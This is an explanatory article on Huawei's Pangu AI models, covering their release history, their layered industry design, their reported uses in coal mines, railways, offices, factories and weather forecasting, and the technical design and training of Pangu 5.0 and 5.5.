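# Huawei's Pangu models from 3.0 to 5.5 and their use in industry

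## What Pangu is and how version 3.0 was designed

Pangu (盘古) is a family of large AI models from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones. It is named after the figure who created the world in Chinese myth. Some Pangu models handle language, like the models behind chatbots. Others inspect photographs of railway wagons, forecast the weather or predict the quality of cement. Huawei Cloud, the part of Huawei that rents out computing power and software over the internet, sells them mostly to companies and public bodies.

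A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and training is the process of setting them. Pretraining is the first and most expensive round, in which the model processes an enormous general collection of text or images and its parameters are adjusted to capture the patterns there. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same parameters to suit one field or task, using a much smaller set of examples from it.

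Many of the newer Pangu language models use a mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece of text through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. One of them, openPangu-2.0-Pro, has about 505 billion parameters but uses only about 18 billion of them on any one piece of text, according to 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026). Huawei trains and runs Pangu on Ascend, its own line of AI processors. Analysys Mason's *Huawei’s ambitions for GenAI go beyond China, and beyond telecoms* (2023) lists the US block on exports of chip-making technology to China, in force since 2019, first among Huawei's motives for building up a domestic supply.

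### Releases and version numbers

Huawei numbers its Pangu models in two separate series. Pangu 3.0, 5.0 and 5.5 are Huawei Cloud's commercial releases. The openPangu series consists of models whose weights (trained parameters) Huawei publishes for download. So openPangu 2.0, from 2026, is newer than Pangu 5.5, from 2025.

- April 2021: Huawei Cloud presents the first Pangu models.
- 7 July 2023: Pangu 3.0.
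- 21 June 2024: Pangu 5.0.
- 20 June 2025: Pangu 5.5.
- 30 June 2025: the first openPangu weights, for a 7-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter mixture of experts.
- 12 June 2026: Huawei announces openPangu 2.0. The weights of the small version, Flash, follow on 30 June, those of Pro on 31 July, and the training code on 28 September.
- 15 November 2026: openPangu-2.1-Pro goes live on Huawei Cloud.

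Pangu 3.0 dates from July 2023, though some reference pages give that date for "version 1.0". *华为盘古大模型* (胡, 胡 and colleagues, 2023), a research note from the brokerage Guosen Securities, puts the start of the project in 2020 and the first public release in April 2021. The dates above for June to September 2026 come from *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源* (李, 2026).

On 1 November 2026, Huawei Cloud announced that it would withdraw the two openPangu 2.0 models from its model-as-a-service platform, where customers pay to call models over the internet. It suggested DeepSeek and GLM models as replacements, according to IT之家's *华为云openPangu两款模型11月6日停售* (2026). Some reports concluded that Huawei Cloud had stopped selling Pangu altogether, which 第一财经's *华为云即将于本月中旬更新上线盘古模型开源版本* (2026) described as a misreading. The successor, openPangu-2.1-Pro, arrived on 15 November with improvements for agents (programs that carry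 out tasks of several steps), coding and the efficiency of running models, according to 每日经济新闻's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro正式上线华为云* (2026). IT之家's *2.1-Pro 接棒* (2026) reported that the 2.0 services shut down on 30 November. Anyone who had downloaded the 2.0 weights could keep running them.

### The launch of 7 July 2023

Zhang Ping'an, the chief executive of Huawei Cloud, introduced Pangu 3.0 at Huawei's developer conference in Dongguan, in southern China. ChatGPT was then about seven months old, and Chinese companies were rushing to release rivals. Zhang counted more than 80 large models released in China in the first half of the year, including some that could write poems and some that could paint, and said Pangu had a different purpose, according to Huawei Central's *Pangu 3.0 focus on tasks and not on poems*.

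In Chinese, the line circulated as 不作诗，只做事 (*bù zuò shī, zhǐ zuò shì*), or "doesn't write poems, only gets things done". It is a pun, since "write poems" and "get things done" differ only in the tone of the last syllable. English accounts lose the pun and disagree on the meaning. TMTPost's *From Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent to SenseTime, Chinese Tech Giants Fuels AI Race* (2023) reports that Pangu does not know how to compose poems, while TechNode reports that Huawei did not design it to. The Chinese phrase allows either reading, but only the second fits the product. Huawei's own launch release, published in the Tanzanian newspaper HabariLeo as *Reshaping Industries with AI* (2023), advertised copywriting and image generation among the new functions. Four weeks later, Huawei put Pangu into its phones' voice assistant, where it could draft text and make pictures on request, as 胡 and colleagues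 describe.

The slogan is better read as a statement about customers. ChatGPT was a general product that anyone with a browser could try, whereas TechNode reported that Pangu 3.0 was not open to individual users and that companies and research institutes were to build their own models on top of it. Huawei (2023) headed its international announcement with a promise to go "beyond Chatbots", and Dao Insights' *Huawei to revolutionise applications of AI with new Pangu model* took the remark about poems as a dig at ChatGPT and at Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu. Tencent also promoted customised models for finance and customer service that same week, according to TMTPost's round-up.

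### Five foundation models

Huawei calls the design of Pangu 3.0 "5+N+X". The 5 stands for five foundation models, which form the lowest layer, L0. N stands for any number of industry models (L1), and X for any number of scenario models for particular tasks (L2).

Huawei trains the foundation models itself, each on very different data, and the customer contributes nothing at this stage. 胡 and colleagues give figures from a Huawei white paper whose language results date from 2021, so the figures show the scale of the earlier models rather than exactly how 3.0 was trained. For the language model, Huawei collected 40 terabytes of web pages and filtered them down to about 647 gigabytes of text from encyclopaedias, news and blogs, social media, and literature (106 gigabytes). The vision model was trained on more than a billion images. The multimodal model, which connects pictures with words, was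 trained on some 350 million pairs of images and matching text.

The prediction model is a collection of about 2,000 smaller models rather than one giant network. It takes tables, such as sensor readings, sales records or company accounts. Software picks suitable models from the collection and merges their outputs, for example to estimate how much ash a batch of washed coal will contain. The scientific computing model works on measurements and simulations, with the equations of physics written into the network. To forecast ocean waves, Huawei trained it on roughly ten years of recorded wave heights. Its forecasts were off by less than 5 centimetres on average, about as accurate as conventional methods, and were far quicker to produce.

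The Pangu 3.0 language model came in four sizes: 10, 38, 71 and 100 billion parameters, according to Jiemian's *Huawei launches Pangu Large Model 3.0*. The largest vision model in the white paper had only about 3 billion. HabariLeo attributes the range of sizes to customers' different needs for latency, the delay before an answer comes back. In a model without experts, every word of output requires arithmetic on every parameter, so the largest version does about ten times the work of the smallest for the same sentence. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the smallest version fills 20 gigabytes of memory and the largest fills 200, so the largest has to be spread over several processors.

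A hotline that must answer callers quickly has good reason to choose the small model, as does an office that can afford only one server. A department that wants a long policy document processed overnight can use the slower, large model. Huawei promised the same functions at every size, but quality may differ, so a buyer would still have to test whether 10 billion parameters were enough for the job.

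### Industry models and scenario models

At L1, Huawei trains a foundation model further on material from one sector. The launch release lists government, finance, manufacturing, mining and meteorology, and 胡 and colleagues add railways and drug molecules. A customer can use the industry model as it is, or train a private version on its own records, starting from either the foundation model or the industry model and using development tools that Huawei supplies.

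Huawei officially trained the standard industry models on open industry datasets, but the examples in the same release suggest it did not keep strictly to them. It trained the manufacturing model on parts data, processes and rules from its own production lines. It trained the finance model on bank policies, procedures and case studies, and the government model on more than 200,000 records that included hotline data. Little of this data looks publicly available, so organizations within each sector would have had to supply it, as Huawei did for manufacturing.

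The L2 layer gives customers something close to a finished tool. Huawei prepares each scenario model for a single task, such as answering a government hotline, helping staff at a bank counter, screening compounds for a drug, spotting foreign objects on a conveyor belt, or predicting the path of a typhoon. The release describes these models as ready to deploy off the shelf. 胡 and colleagues say so too, but elsewhere in the same note they describe L2 as models that users can train for themselves. Both descriptions can be true, since a mine might install the conveyor-belt model as delivered and then tune it on footage from its own cameras.

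The three layers describe a real sequence of training for language and vision, but for weather they are closer to marketing categories. The brokerage note lists Pangu-Weather, Huawei's forecasting model, as an example of the scientific computing model at L0 and again as an industry model at L1, while its typhoon forecasts count as a scenario at L2. Huawei trained it on 43 years of global weather data, so it did not start as a general model that was later adapted to meteorology.

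Huawei also promoted what it called a decoupled design, in which a customer could upgrade the foundation model or only the set of functions on top. A customer who upgrades the foundation model will normally have to repeat any fine-tuning, because fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of one particular model and those adjustments do not carry over to a successor with different parameters. The customer can reuse its dataset and any tests it has built to check the results.

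### One call to a hotline

Residents of most Chinese cities can call 12345 with questions for the local government. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, worked with Huawei on Xiaofu, an assistant that runs on the government model. You Peng, a product director at Huawei Cloud, told the conference that the training data included 12345 records, policy documents and government encyclopaedias, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils new AI model Pangu 3.0 in ChatGPT rush* (2023).

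Suppose a woman calls to say that her father has moved in with her from another province, takes heart medicine, and needs to see a doctor in Shenzhen. Speech recognition turns the call into text. Pretraining at L0 gives the model enough ordinary Chinese to identify the father as the patient and the call as a request for guidance, not a report of an emergency. She doesn't name a government procedure, but L1 training on policies and past enquiries has linked questions like hers to the rules on using health insurance outside one's home province. At L2, Xiaofu has the narrow task of matching her intention to an item on a predefined list of services, so that she or the clerk handling the call gets the right procedure. Choosing from a list is safer than composing an answer about the law from scratch, though a wrong match will still direct her to the wrong service.

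According to Huawei's account of the training, the caller would reach a single model rather than three in turn. That model's parameters carry the effects of all the earlier training rounds.

### Why sell it this way

One argument for the design was lower cost. Before pretrained models, a developer building AI for a factory or a mine had to choose a model, gather data and tune the system separately for every task. 胡 and colleagues compare this to a small workshop, where little of what the developer learns on one job helps with the next. With a pretrained foundation, Huawei does the expensive general training once, and each new task needs far fewer examples. According to the company, this reduced the data needed for vision models by more than 80 per cent.

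The other part was data that no general model had been trained on because it wasn't on the public web, such as a particular bank's internal procedures or images of loose anchor bolts on a particular mine's conveyor. Tang Daosheng, who ran Tencent's cloud business, argued at a Shanghai conference the same week that a general model might solve 70 to 80 per cent of the problems across a hundred scenarios and still not fully meet a company's needs in any one of them. If he is right, the valuable step is closing that remaining gap, which depends on records that only the customer holds.

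Sector data cannot make up for a weak general model, however. Fine-tuning on hotline records teaches a model which procedure fits which question, but it does much less to improve reasoning through unusual cases, which depends mainly on the underlying general model. 黄's *余承东开始反思盘古大模型了*, a June 2026 article on Pangu's change of leadership in autumn 2025, describes the industry-first approach as reasonable for its time, until competition from 2023 onwards shifted to general ability and winning over developers.

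Many of Huawei's intended customers were unwilling or legally unable to send their records to another company's data centre. Huawei therefore offered Pangu 3.0 on its public cloud, in a dedicated zone of that cloud, or as a hybrid cloud, which keeps part of the system on the customer's own premises. With the hybrid option, a bank could train the model on its case files without the files leaving its premises. Huawei also sold the machines needed for this training.

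## What Pangu does in mines, railways, offices and factories

Most published results for Pangu come from press releases and customer stories on Huawei's own websites. Results in coal mining and weather forecasting can be checked more closely, because Huawei's main mining partner is a listed company that has to publish accounts, and outside scientists have run the weather model themselves.

### Coal mines

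On 18 July 2023, eleven days after releasing Pangu 3.0, Huawei launched the Pangu Mine Model with Shandong Energy, China's third-largest coal producer, and Yunding Technology, the producer's listed software subsidiary. The model covered 21 tasks in nine operations, including cutting coal, driving tunnels, hoisting, preventing rock bursts and coking, according to Huawei's release, *Shandong Energy and Huawei Launch World's First Commercial Large AI Model* (PR Newswire, 2023).

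Shandong Energy already used AI in its mines, but with the older approach of building a separate model for each task. According to Huawei's *Shandong Energy Group Pioneers Intelligent Mining*, accuracy fell when working conditions changed, and the work needed specialists that ordinary mines don't employ.

Under the new arrangement, a single centre at group level trains the models, and each mine runs the finished versions on its own footage. New images go back to the centre for further training. Huawei had already pretrained its vision model, partly on 100 terabytes of video, so developers needed fewer labelled examples from the mines. They also trained the models to treat anything unexpected as abnormal, which suits mines because they have plenty of footage of normal work and very little of accidents. The first site was Xinglongzhuang, a showcase mine, and the plan was to copy its model to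 more than 70 other mines.

In deep seams, pressure can make coal and rock burst into a tunnel. Miners drill holes to relieve the pressure, but a hole that is too short may not work. At the Lilou mine, cameras film the drilling, and the model measures the depth and counts the holes. If a hole is too short, an alarm alerts the crew while they are still on site, according to Huawei Cloud's *Shandong Energy Group*. The staff responsible for preventing bursts then verify the results. According to the 2023 release, the system cut their review work by 82 per cent and shortened a check from three days to 10 minutes. Yunding still gave a figure of 80 per cent in its annual report for 2025.

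The release also mentions a "100% acceptance rate", which seems to mean that every hole passed. This is weak evidence about the model, since a model that missed short holes would also produce a high pass rate. The release doesn't give the number of short holes the model missed, which would be more useful.

Xinglongzhuang used the same kind of video analysis to spot people entering dangerous areas. Huawei Cloud reports accuracy of over 90 per cent, about 10 per cent better than smaller models, but doesn't define accuracy. If it means the share of intrusions detected, the system could miss nearly one in ten, and the mine would still need its barriers and cut-off switches. Huawei also says manual inspections went from daily to weekly, so a problem the cameras miss could go unnoticed for several days.

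In coal washing, the plant separates coal from stone in a dense liquid. A prediction model estimates how much ash the washed coal will contain, and the controls use this estimate to adjust the liquid's density and the inlet pressure to keep the ash steady. A bad estimate would leave too much ash in the product or throw good coal out with the stone. Huawei Cloud says the system yields 0.1 to 0.2 per cent more clean coal, or 8,000 tonnes a year at a mine the size of Jining No. 2. The percentage gain is tiny but believable, and worthwhile at that volume.

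Huawei says that with one central model in place of separate ones, the average effort to deliver a model for one task fell from 18 person-days to 12. That saving is useful, but modest compared with the release's claim of moving from the workshop to the factory. *Building “intelligent brains + intelligent factories” for mines*, an article by Yunding's general manager, Liu, gives better evidence. By early 2024, Yunding had designed 67 applications, and Shandong Energy had made 682 installations at 32 mining units. That is roughly ten installations per design, so the company was clearly reusing its work, though Liu does not say how much retraining each copy needed. Huawei's English page says that a model moved to a new task has "a detection accuracy of over 23%". Accuracy that low would be useless in a mine, so the figure was presumably meant as an improvement.

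The effect on the workforce is also unclear. Huawei says most mining workers have moved above ground, while Huawei Cloud says only that the underground workforce has shrunk, and neither gives a headcount.

### Freight wagons

Chinese railways photograph passing freight trains with cameras beside and between the tracks. They take about 80 pictures of each wagon, or some 4,000 for a train of 50 wagons. Inspectors used to look through all of them for cracks, loose parts and other faults. At the Zhengzhou North depot, each inspector had to view an average of 15,000 pictures a day, according to Huawei.

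The Pangu Railway Model, built on Huawei's vision model, first locates the large components in an image and then looks for local faults. It covers 307 fault types listed in the official maintenance rules and more than 100 others. It identifies and discards 95 per cent of fault-free images, leaving an inspector about 200 images per train, according to Global Railway Review. At Zhengzhou, fewer than four false alarms remain per train, and these take up little of an inspector's time.

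Staff still review and validate what the model flags. The work used to take four or five people 15 minutes per train and now takes one or two people five to eight minutes, according to figures that Huawei gave Railway Gazette International. That cuts the labour per train from at least 60 person-minutes to at most 16. Huawei says the depot ran normally with half its usual staff in November 2022, during the pandemic. The system was therefore in use before Pangu 3.0 existed.

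A missed fault matters much more than a false alarm, but Huawei's statements about missed faults vary. It puts the overall fault identification rate at 99.3 per cent, which would leave seven faults in every thousand undetected. Xiang Xi, a vice president in Huawei's aviation and rail business, told Global Railway Review in 2023 that the omission rate for key faults was "almost zero". Railway Pro quotes Zhang Ping'an, then head of Huawei Cloud, as saying that the omission rate "is zero". These figures would be consistent if all the missed faults were minor, but Zhang did not limit his claim to key faults.

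To measure missed faults properly, someone has to examine a sample of the pictures the model discarded. Huawei does not describe such a check in these accounts, and it gives no identification rate for inspectors working alone, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The unexamined pictures also affect retraining, because inspectors label abnormal pictures for the training data but normally see only those the model passes on. A type of fault that the model regularly overlooks could stay out of the new data until somebody finds it on the wagon.

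### Public offices and bank branches

Less has been published about the language model. A clerk can correct Xiaofu, Futian's hotline assistant, when it picks the wrong service, but a caller dealing with it alone may not notice the mistake.

Other government uses rely on images. Huawei Cloud's product page, *Pangu Large Models*, describes a document checker for offices such as social security departments. It checks that an applicant has uploaded the right kind of identity card or diploma, that the names match and that no signature is missing. This task suits a model because it is tedious and has clear rules, but a false mismatch could send back a valid application. City governments can also connect street cameras to the vision model to find overflowing bins, unlicensed stalls, illegal parking or flooded roads. Staff still have to go and deal with each problem, so a false report wastes a trip.

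For banks, the page describes an assistant that looks up personnel details, regulations and procedures for staff and helps them write reports, emails and meeting minutes. Employees can catch clumsy writing by reading a draft before they send it, but they may not notice a wrong rule, since they asked because they didn't know the rule. The page lists things a customer could do with Pangu, but it names no bank and gives no error rates or time savings for these assistants or for the government uses.

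### Blast furnaces and cement kilns

A factory that wants to save fuel needs a forecast of how changing a setting will affect the product. The prediction model makes this forecast from process settings, machine logs and sometimes images of the product.

The Chinese steelmaker Baowu uses Pangu on blast furnaces, where iron that is too cool flows badly and iron that is too hot wastes fuel. Huawei Cloud (2025) reports that the temperature of Baowu's molten iron now meets the target more than 90 per cent of the time. It says this saves 2 kilograms of fuel per tonne of iron, or 20 tonnes per furnace per day. The two figures are consistent for a large furnace making 10,000 tonnes of iron a day. Blast furnaces typically burn around 500 kilograms of fuel per tonne, so the saving is about 0.4 per cent. Huawei Cloud doesn't say how often the temperature met the target before, or whether an operator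 approves each adjustment.

Conch Cement's kilns make clinker, the hard lumps that mills grind into cement. A standard strength test takes 28 days, and by then the plant has made much more clinker. Pangu predicts the 3-day and 28-day strength, so staff can adjust the raw materials sooner and use more construction and industrial waste without weakening the cement. Conch can later check the predictions against the physical tests, but Huawei Cloud published no error figure. In September 2026, the two companies launched a platform for managing open-pit mines, according to International Cement Review's *Conch Cement and Huawei expand AI collaboration* (2026). The article gives no results for the platform and does not mention Pangu.

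Chinalco's Yunnan company uses predictions to decide when to feed aluminium oxide into its smelting cells and how much fluoride salt to add. Huawei Cloud says this saves 26 million kilowatt-hours a year, roughly enough to smelt 1,900 tonnes of aluminium. Tianjin Energy, which predicts demand for heating, reportedly used 10 per cent less energy in the winter of 2024–25. A mild winter could account for part of the drop, and Huawei Cloud does not say whether the figure is adjusted for the weather.

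Yunding Technology's *2025 年年度报告* (2026) gives the company's own figures for two systems. At a methanol plant, software that continuously searches for better settings has cut steam use per tonne by about 3.2 per cent, saving around 4.5 million yuan a year. Another system, which blends coal for gasification, reduced its error from 8 to 3 per cent and saves 0.5 yuan per tonne of coal. Yunding sells both under the name of its own chemical-industry model, Fuxi, so the results show what this kind of software can do in a plant but cannot simply be credited to Pangu.

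### Pangu-Weather, the model that outsiders could test

Pangu-Weather has much better evidence behind it. Bi, Xie and colleagues at Huawei described it in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, which *Nature* published on 5 July 2023. They collected 43 years of data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European weather centre, ECMWF. They trained the model on 39 of those years and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

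The model divides the globe into cells of a quarter of a degree, about 25 kilometres. For each cell, it takes in temperature, humidity, wind and geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure level) at 13 levels of the atmosphere, plus four surface measurements. It then outputs the same quantities for a later time. Huawei trained four versions, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. A 31-hour forecast uses the 24-hour, 6-hour and 1-hour versions in turn, which accumulates less error than running the 1-hour version 31 times.

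In the main test, the researchers made forecasts for 2018, a year excluded from the model's training data, and compared them with ERA5 and with ECMWF's own forecasts. A standard measure is the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometres up. Five days ahead, Pangu-Weather's typical error was about 30 metres, against 34 for ECMWF. For 88 tropical cyclones that year, its forecasts of the centre's position were off by an average of 120 kilometres after three days, against 162 for ECMWF, and 196 kilometres after five days, against 272. Ma and Wang (2023) report in *Huawei unveils new Pangu version* that it was also some 10,000 times faster than conventional forecasting.

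Huawei told Ma and Wang that the paper provided "independent verifications", but that overstates its independence, because every author worked for Huawei. Peer review was a real check, but ECMWF ran a more independent test after Huawei released the trained weights. It started the model from its own live estimates of the current weather, which is harder than starting from a polished reconstruction of past weather. In *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2024), Ben Bouallègue and colleagues at the centre found that Pangu-Weather's accuracy was comparable to that of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. They also found that it blurred fine detail, developed larger biases at longer range and underestimated the strength of tropical cyclones, so a forecaster could rely on it more for a storm's path than for its strength.

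In November 2023, Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast beat ECMWF's main forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Its successor GenCast, published in December 2024, produces a range of possible forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is, and it beat ECMWF's equivalent on 97 per cent of the measures tested. ECMWF put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025 and added a version with a range of forecasts that July. It still runs its physics-based system alongside them.

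Huawei has extended its weather model too. The 2023 version did not predict rain, but the product page now lists global rainfall forecasts for up to seven days, along with forecasts of typhoon tracks and air pollution. Shenzhen's weather bureau built a regional model on Pangu that produces a range of forecasts, and Chongqing's bureau built one that forecasts 12 hours ahead.

Weather forecasts are unusually easy to check because anyone can compare them with the actual weather within days. Mines and steelworks keep their records private, but they could still publish the same kind of test, with a held-out period, a comparison with the old method and a count of errors.

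### What the scenario counts measure

Huawei prefers to report how many uses Pangu has. In July 2023, it claimed more than 400 "scenarios" in over 10 sectors, as Ma and Wang reported. In June 2025, Huawei Cloud claimed more than 500 in over 30 industries, and PR Newswire's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* (2025) repeated those numbers that September. The number of industries roughly tripled, while the number of uses grew by about a quarter. Huawei may have expanded into many new industries with only a few uses in each, or it may have split the existing ones into narrower categories.

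Huawei appears to count a scenario as a type of use, such as checking drill holes, regardless of how many sites use it. If it counted installations, the 682 at Shandong Energy would exceed its worldwide total. The counts therefore give some idea of variety, but they don't show how many people use a system, how often it is right, or whether a customer kept it after the pilot.

Yunding's revenue has not always risen with its number of applications. The company had more than 110 types of application at over 70 organisations in March 2025, according to Yunding Technology, and more than 220 at over 120 organisations by the end of the year. By mid-2026 it had over 280 types, but its first-half revenue fell by 17 per cent from a year earlier, to 531 million yuan. Yunding Technology (2026) blames slower spending by energy customers and projects due for completion later in the year, and notes that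 new contracts rose by 31 per cent.

AI brought Yunding 253 million yuan in revenue in 2025, about a sixth of its sales. But Shandong Energy, its controlling shareholder, accounted for 66 per cent of all sales that year, so much of the demand came from within its own corporate group. The wider market is large, with 1,066 "intelligent" coal mines in China at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Smart technologies power high-quality development of China's mining industry* (2026). The technology is also unfinished. Zhang (2026) reports in *China to accelerate AI, robot use in high-risk coal mines* that a government plan in August 2026 still called for breakthroughs in coal models' perception, decision-making and control.

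### Customers and other models

Yunding now puts its own name on more of the product. The business review in its 2025 report describes the mining model as a joint release with partners and never uses the name Pangu, though it mentions adapting models to Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2026 Yunding launched a range of AI products called Shanhai. This doesn't prove that Yunding replaced the underlying model, but mines that buy Shanhai may not know or care whose model it contains.

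DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose openly available models became very popular in early 2025, has won the kind of customers Huawei wanted. In February 2025, Futian, the district that had worked with Huawei on Xiaofu, introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek for 240 kinds of government work, according to Chinese press reports at the time. A coal mine in Shanxi province also chose DeepSeek for its main AI project that year, according to China Daily (2025). Futian's use of DeepSeek is more awkward for Huawei, although a district can easily run both DeepSeek and Pangu. The mine is at most a missed sale for Huawei, as there is no sign that it had used Pangu before.

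Language work is the easiest to move to another model. An office can give its documents and instructions to a different model and compare the answers in an afternoon, and Huawei Cloud's platform offers other companies' models alongside Pangu. A system that recognises 430 wagon faults or controls a coal washer depends on years of labelled pictures or plant records, so a general chatbot cannot replace it.

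## How the models of Pangu 5.0 and 5.5 work

Pangu 3.0's language model came in four sizes, from 10 to 100 billion parameters. Pangu 5.0 widened that range at both ends in June 2024. A year later, Pangu 5.5 added a 718-billion-parameter model that can reason at length before it answers.

### The four sizes of Pangu 5.0

*Huawei launches Pangu large model 5.0 at HDC 2024* (Gabriella, 2024) lists three areas of improvement: a full range of sizes, more types of data, and stronger reasoning. The sizes and uses below come from Huawei Central. The last column assumes two bytes per parameter.

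| Series | Parameters | Intended use | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | about 1 billion | apps on phones, tablets and PCs | 2 GB |
| P | about 10 billion | quick, cheap answers | 20 GB |
| U | 135 or 230 billion | complex work, and as a base for other models | 270 or 460 GB |
| S | about a trillion | work that spans several fields or tasks | 2,000 GB |

In September 2024, Huawei Cloud described the models' sizes only as billions, tens of billions, hundreds of billions and trillions of parameters, which fits the table but doesn't confirm the exact figures. The 135-billion figure does match Pangu Ultra, a model without experts that Huawei's researchers described in April 2025. Huawei Cloud also urged customers in the September announcement not to assume that bigger models are always better. That was reasonable advice for uses such as a hotline or a phone, but Huawei's flagship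 model the following year had 718 billion parameters.

### The 718-billion-parameter model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In most layers of the 718-billion-parameter model, a small network called a router gives each of 256 experts a score for the current token. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. It also adds the output of one further expert, which processes every token. The next layer uses its own router to choose from its own 256 experts.

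The 718-billion-parameter model uses about 39 billion parameters, or 5 per cent of the total, to process each token. The amount of computation is therefore closer to that of a 39-billion-parameter model, but the chips still have to store all the parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes. Huawei's installation guide for the published weights, *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025), specifies at least 32 chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each.

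In May 2025, a month before the launch of Pangu 5.5, Huawei's Pangu Team described a model of this size in the technical report *Pangu Ultra MoE*. It is almost certainly the model that Huawei Cloud sold, because the total size and number of experts are the same, and Developing Telecoms' *Huawei Cloud upgrades LLMs with Pangu Models 5.5* (2025) calls the commercial model an "ultra-MoE". However, the launch announcement doesn't name the report, and Huawei may have trained the commercial version further, so the report's test scores may not apply to it exactly.

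### Choosing a design by simulation

Training a model this large costs too much for a team to build several and keep the best, so the Pangu Team began with a 20-billion-parameter test model. They varied the number of experts while holding the number of active parameters constant. The model learned clearly better with 256 experts than with 64 or 128, but using 512 brought little further improvement.

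The team then drew up about 10,000 combinations of layer count, layer width and other settings for a model of roughly 700 billion parameters. A simulator estimated how long each design would take on Ascend 910B chips, including time for arithmetic, memory access and communication between chips. The winning design had 61 layers, each 7,680 numbers wide. In simulation, it trained nearly 15 per cent faster than a design with 66 layers of the same width.

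The width suits Ascend chips. Their matrix unit multiplies 16-by-16 blocks of numbers, so the team wanted dimensions that were multiples of 256, which still divide into full blocks when several chips share a matrix. The chips also have a lot of arithmetic power relative to the speed of their memory and connections. Wide layers use that power, as does the model's compressed form of attention (the step that relates a token to earlier ones), which does extra arithmetic to avoid moving data.

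The simulator predicted that one training step on about 6,000 chips would take 15.5 seconds, but the real step took 17.2. It had also underestimated the time by a similar proportion in a small trial on 128 chips. An error in the same direction for every design shouldn't change the ranking much, though it could swap designs that were only a few per cent apart. The simulator measured only speed, so the team relied on its small experiments and on earlier research into the best ratio of depth to width for its assumption that a fast design would also learn well.

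### Training on 6,000 chips

The full system processed 1.46 million tokens a second, so a trillion tokens would take about eight days. It reached 30.0 per cent of the chips' theoretical computing speed, up from 18.9 per cent in an earlier setup with about 4,000 chips. This measure counts only the arithmetic that the model needs. The other 70 per cent is lost while chips wait for memory, other chips or instructions, and when they repeat calculations.

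The team made four main changes:

- **Memory:** The chips discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them later, or moved them temporarily to the host computer's memory.
- **Communication:** The chips exchanged data while they were calculating, instead of stopping to do so.
- **Instructions:** The ordinary processors that hand out work to the Ascend chips did so with fewer delays.
- **Combined operations:** The chips ran several small operations as one, which reduced trips to memory.

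Together, these raised the achieved computing speed by 58.7 per cent. The instruction changes contributed the most, about 21 percentage points, so a substantial part of the original problem lay outside the AI chips.

For comparison, Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on Nvidia chips. That model had no experts, which made it easier to spread evenly over many chips. Huawei's 30 per cent looks respectable for a mixture of experts, and it was enough to train a very large model. Huawei has since used the 910B for all the pretraining of the 505-billion-parameter openPangu-2.0-Pro, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei open sources 505B openPangu AI drops weights and code* (2026).

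### Grouped experts in Pangu Pro MoE

The experts in a model sit on different chips, and some are used more often than others, which creates a scheduling problem. The Pangu Team proposed a solution in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), its report on the 72-billion-parameter model that Huawei published in June 2025. Outsiders soon disputed the model's origin.

The report gives an example with four chips that hold six experts each, where each token needs eight experts. An ordinary router picks the eight experts with the highest scores, whichever chips they are on. Here, none of the eight is on the first chip, four are on the second, and the other four are on the remaining two chips. The first chip sits idle while the second runs four experts, and the next layer can't start until the second chip has finished.

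With grouped experts, the router picks the best two on each chip. The token still gets eight experts, but no chip runs more than two, so this step should take roughly half as long. The team measures imbalance as the difference in load between the busiest and least busy chips, divided by the number of tokens. For this token, the score falls from 4 to 0.

Handling many tokens at once cancels out only some of the imbalance. The team simulated 16 tokens with 64 experts on eight chips, choosing experts at random, and found some imbalance almost every time. Real routers choose some experts more often than others, which can increase the imbalance.

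Grouping narrows the router's choice of experts. In the example, the router has to replace two of the four high-scoring experts on the second chip with two lower-scoring ones on the first. Pangu Pro MoE is stricter, since its 64 experts form eight groups and the router takes exactly one from each. Equal numbers of experts also don't guarantee equal running times. In actual training, the gap between chips shrank by "over 50%" but did not disappear.

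The 718-billion-parameter model keeps ordinary routing. The team added a mild penalty during training for overusing the same experts, and software that predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips. The team also considered capping each expert's load and dropping the extra tokens, which would then skip the layer. But with a cap of 1.5 times the average load, the large model would have dropped about 8 per cent of tokens, and dropping tokens had already made the smaller test model learn less well.

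### Quick and slow reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives an answer. This helps with hard problems but wastes time and computing power on easy ones. Pangu 5.5 is supposed to select automatically whether to write out its working, based on the problem's difficulty. *Pangu Embedded* (2025) explains how the Pangu Team trained this ability into a 7-billion-parameter model. Huawei Cloud's brief account of 5.5 also mentions two-phase training and examples sorted by difficulty, so the larger model was probably trained in a similar way.

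The team taught the model slow reasoning first. A teacher model wrote out solutions, and the student model attempted each problem several times. A problem's difficulty was the share of attempts the student got wrong, so six correct answers out of ten meant a difficulty of 0.4. The team favoured problems with a difficulty slightly below 0.5, which were neither too easy nor too hard for the student. In a preliminary experiment, training on a balanced mix of easy and hard problems raised the score on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, to 50.4 per cent, compared with 43.3 per cent without selection. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried many answers and training made those with high rewards more likely.

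In the second phase, language models graded maths questions from 1 to 5 for the amount of calculation and the number of reasoning steps they required. Questions with no grade above 2 counted as easy, and the team paired them with short correct answers. It paired the rest with long solutions that had their reasoning inside a marked block. After training on about 300,000 examples of each kind, the model opened a reasoning block when a question resembled the hard ones and skipped it otherwise, without a separate program making the decision.

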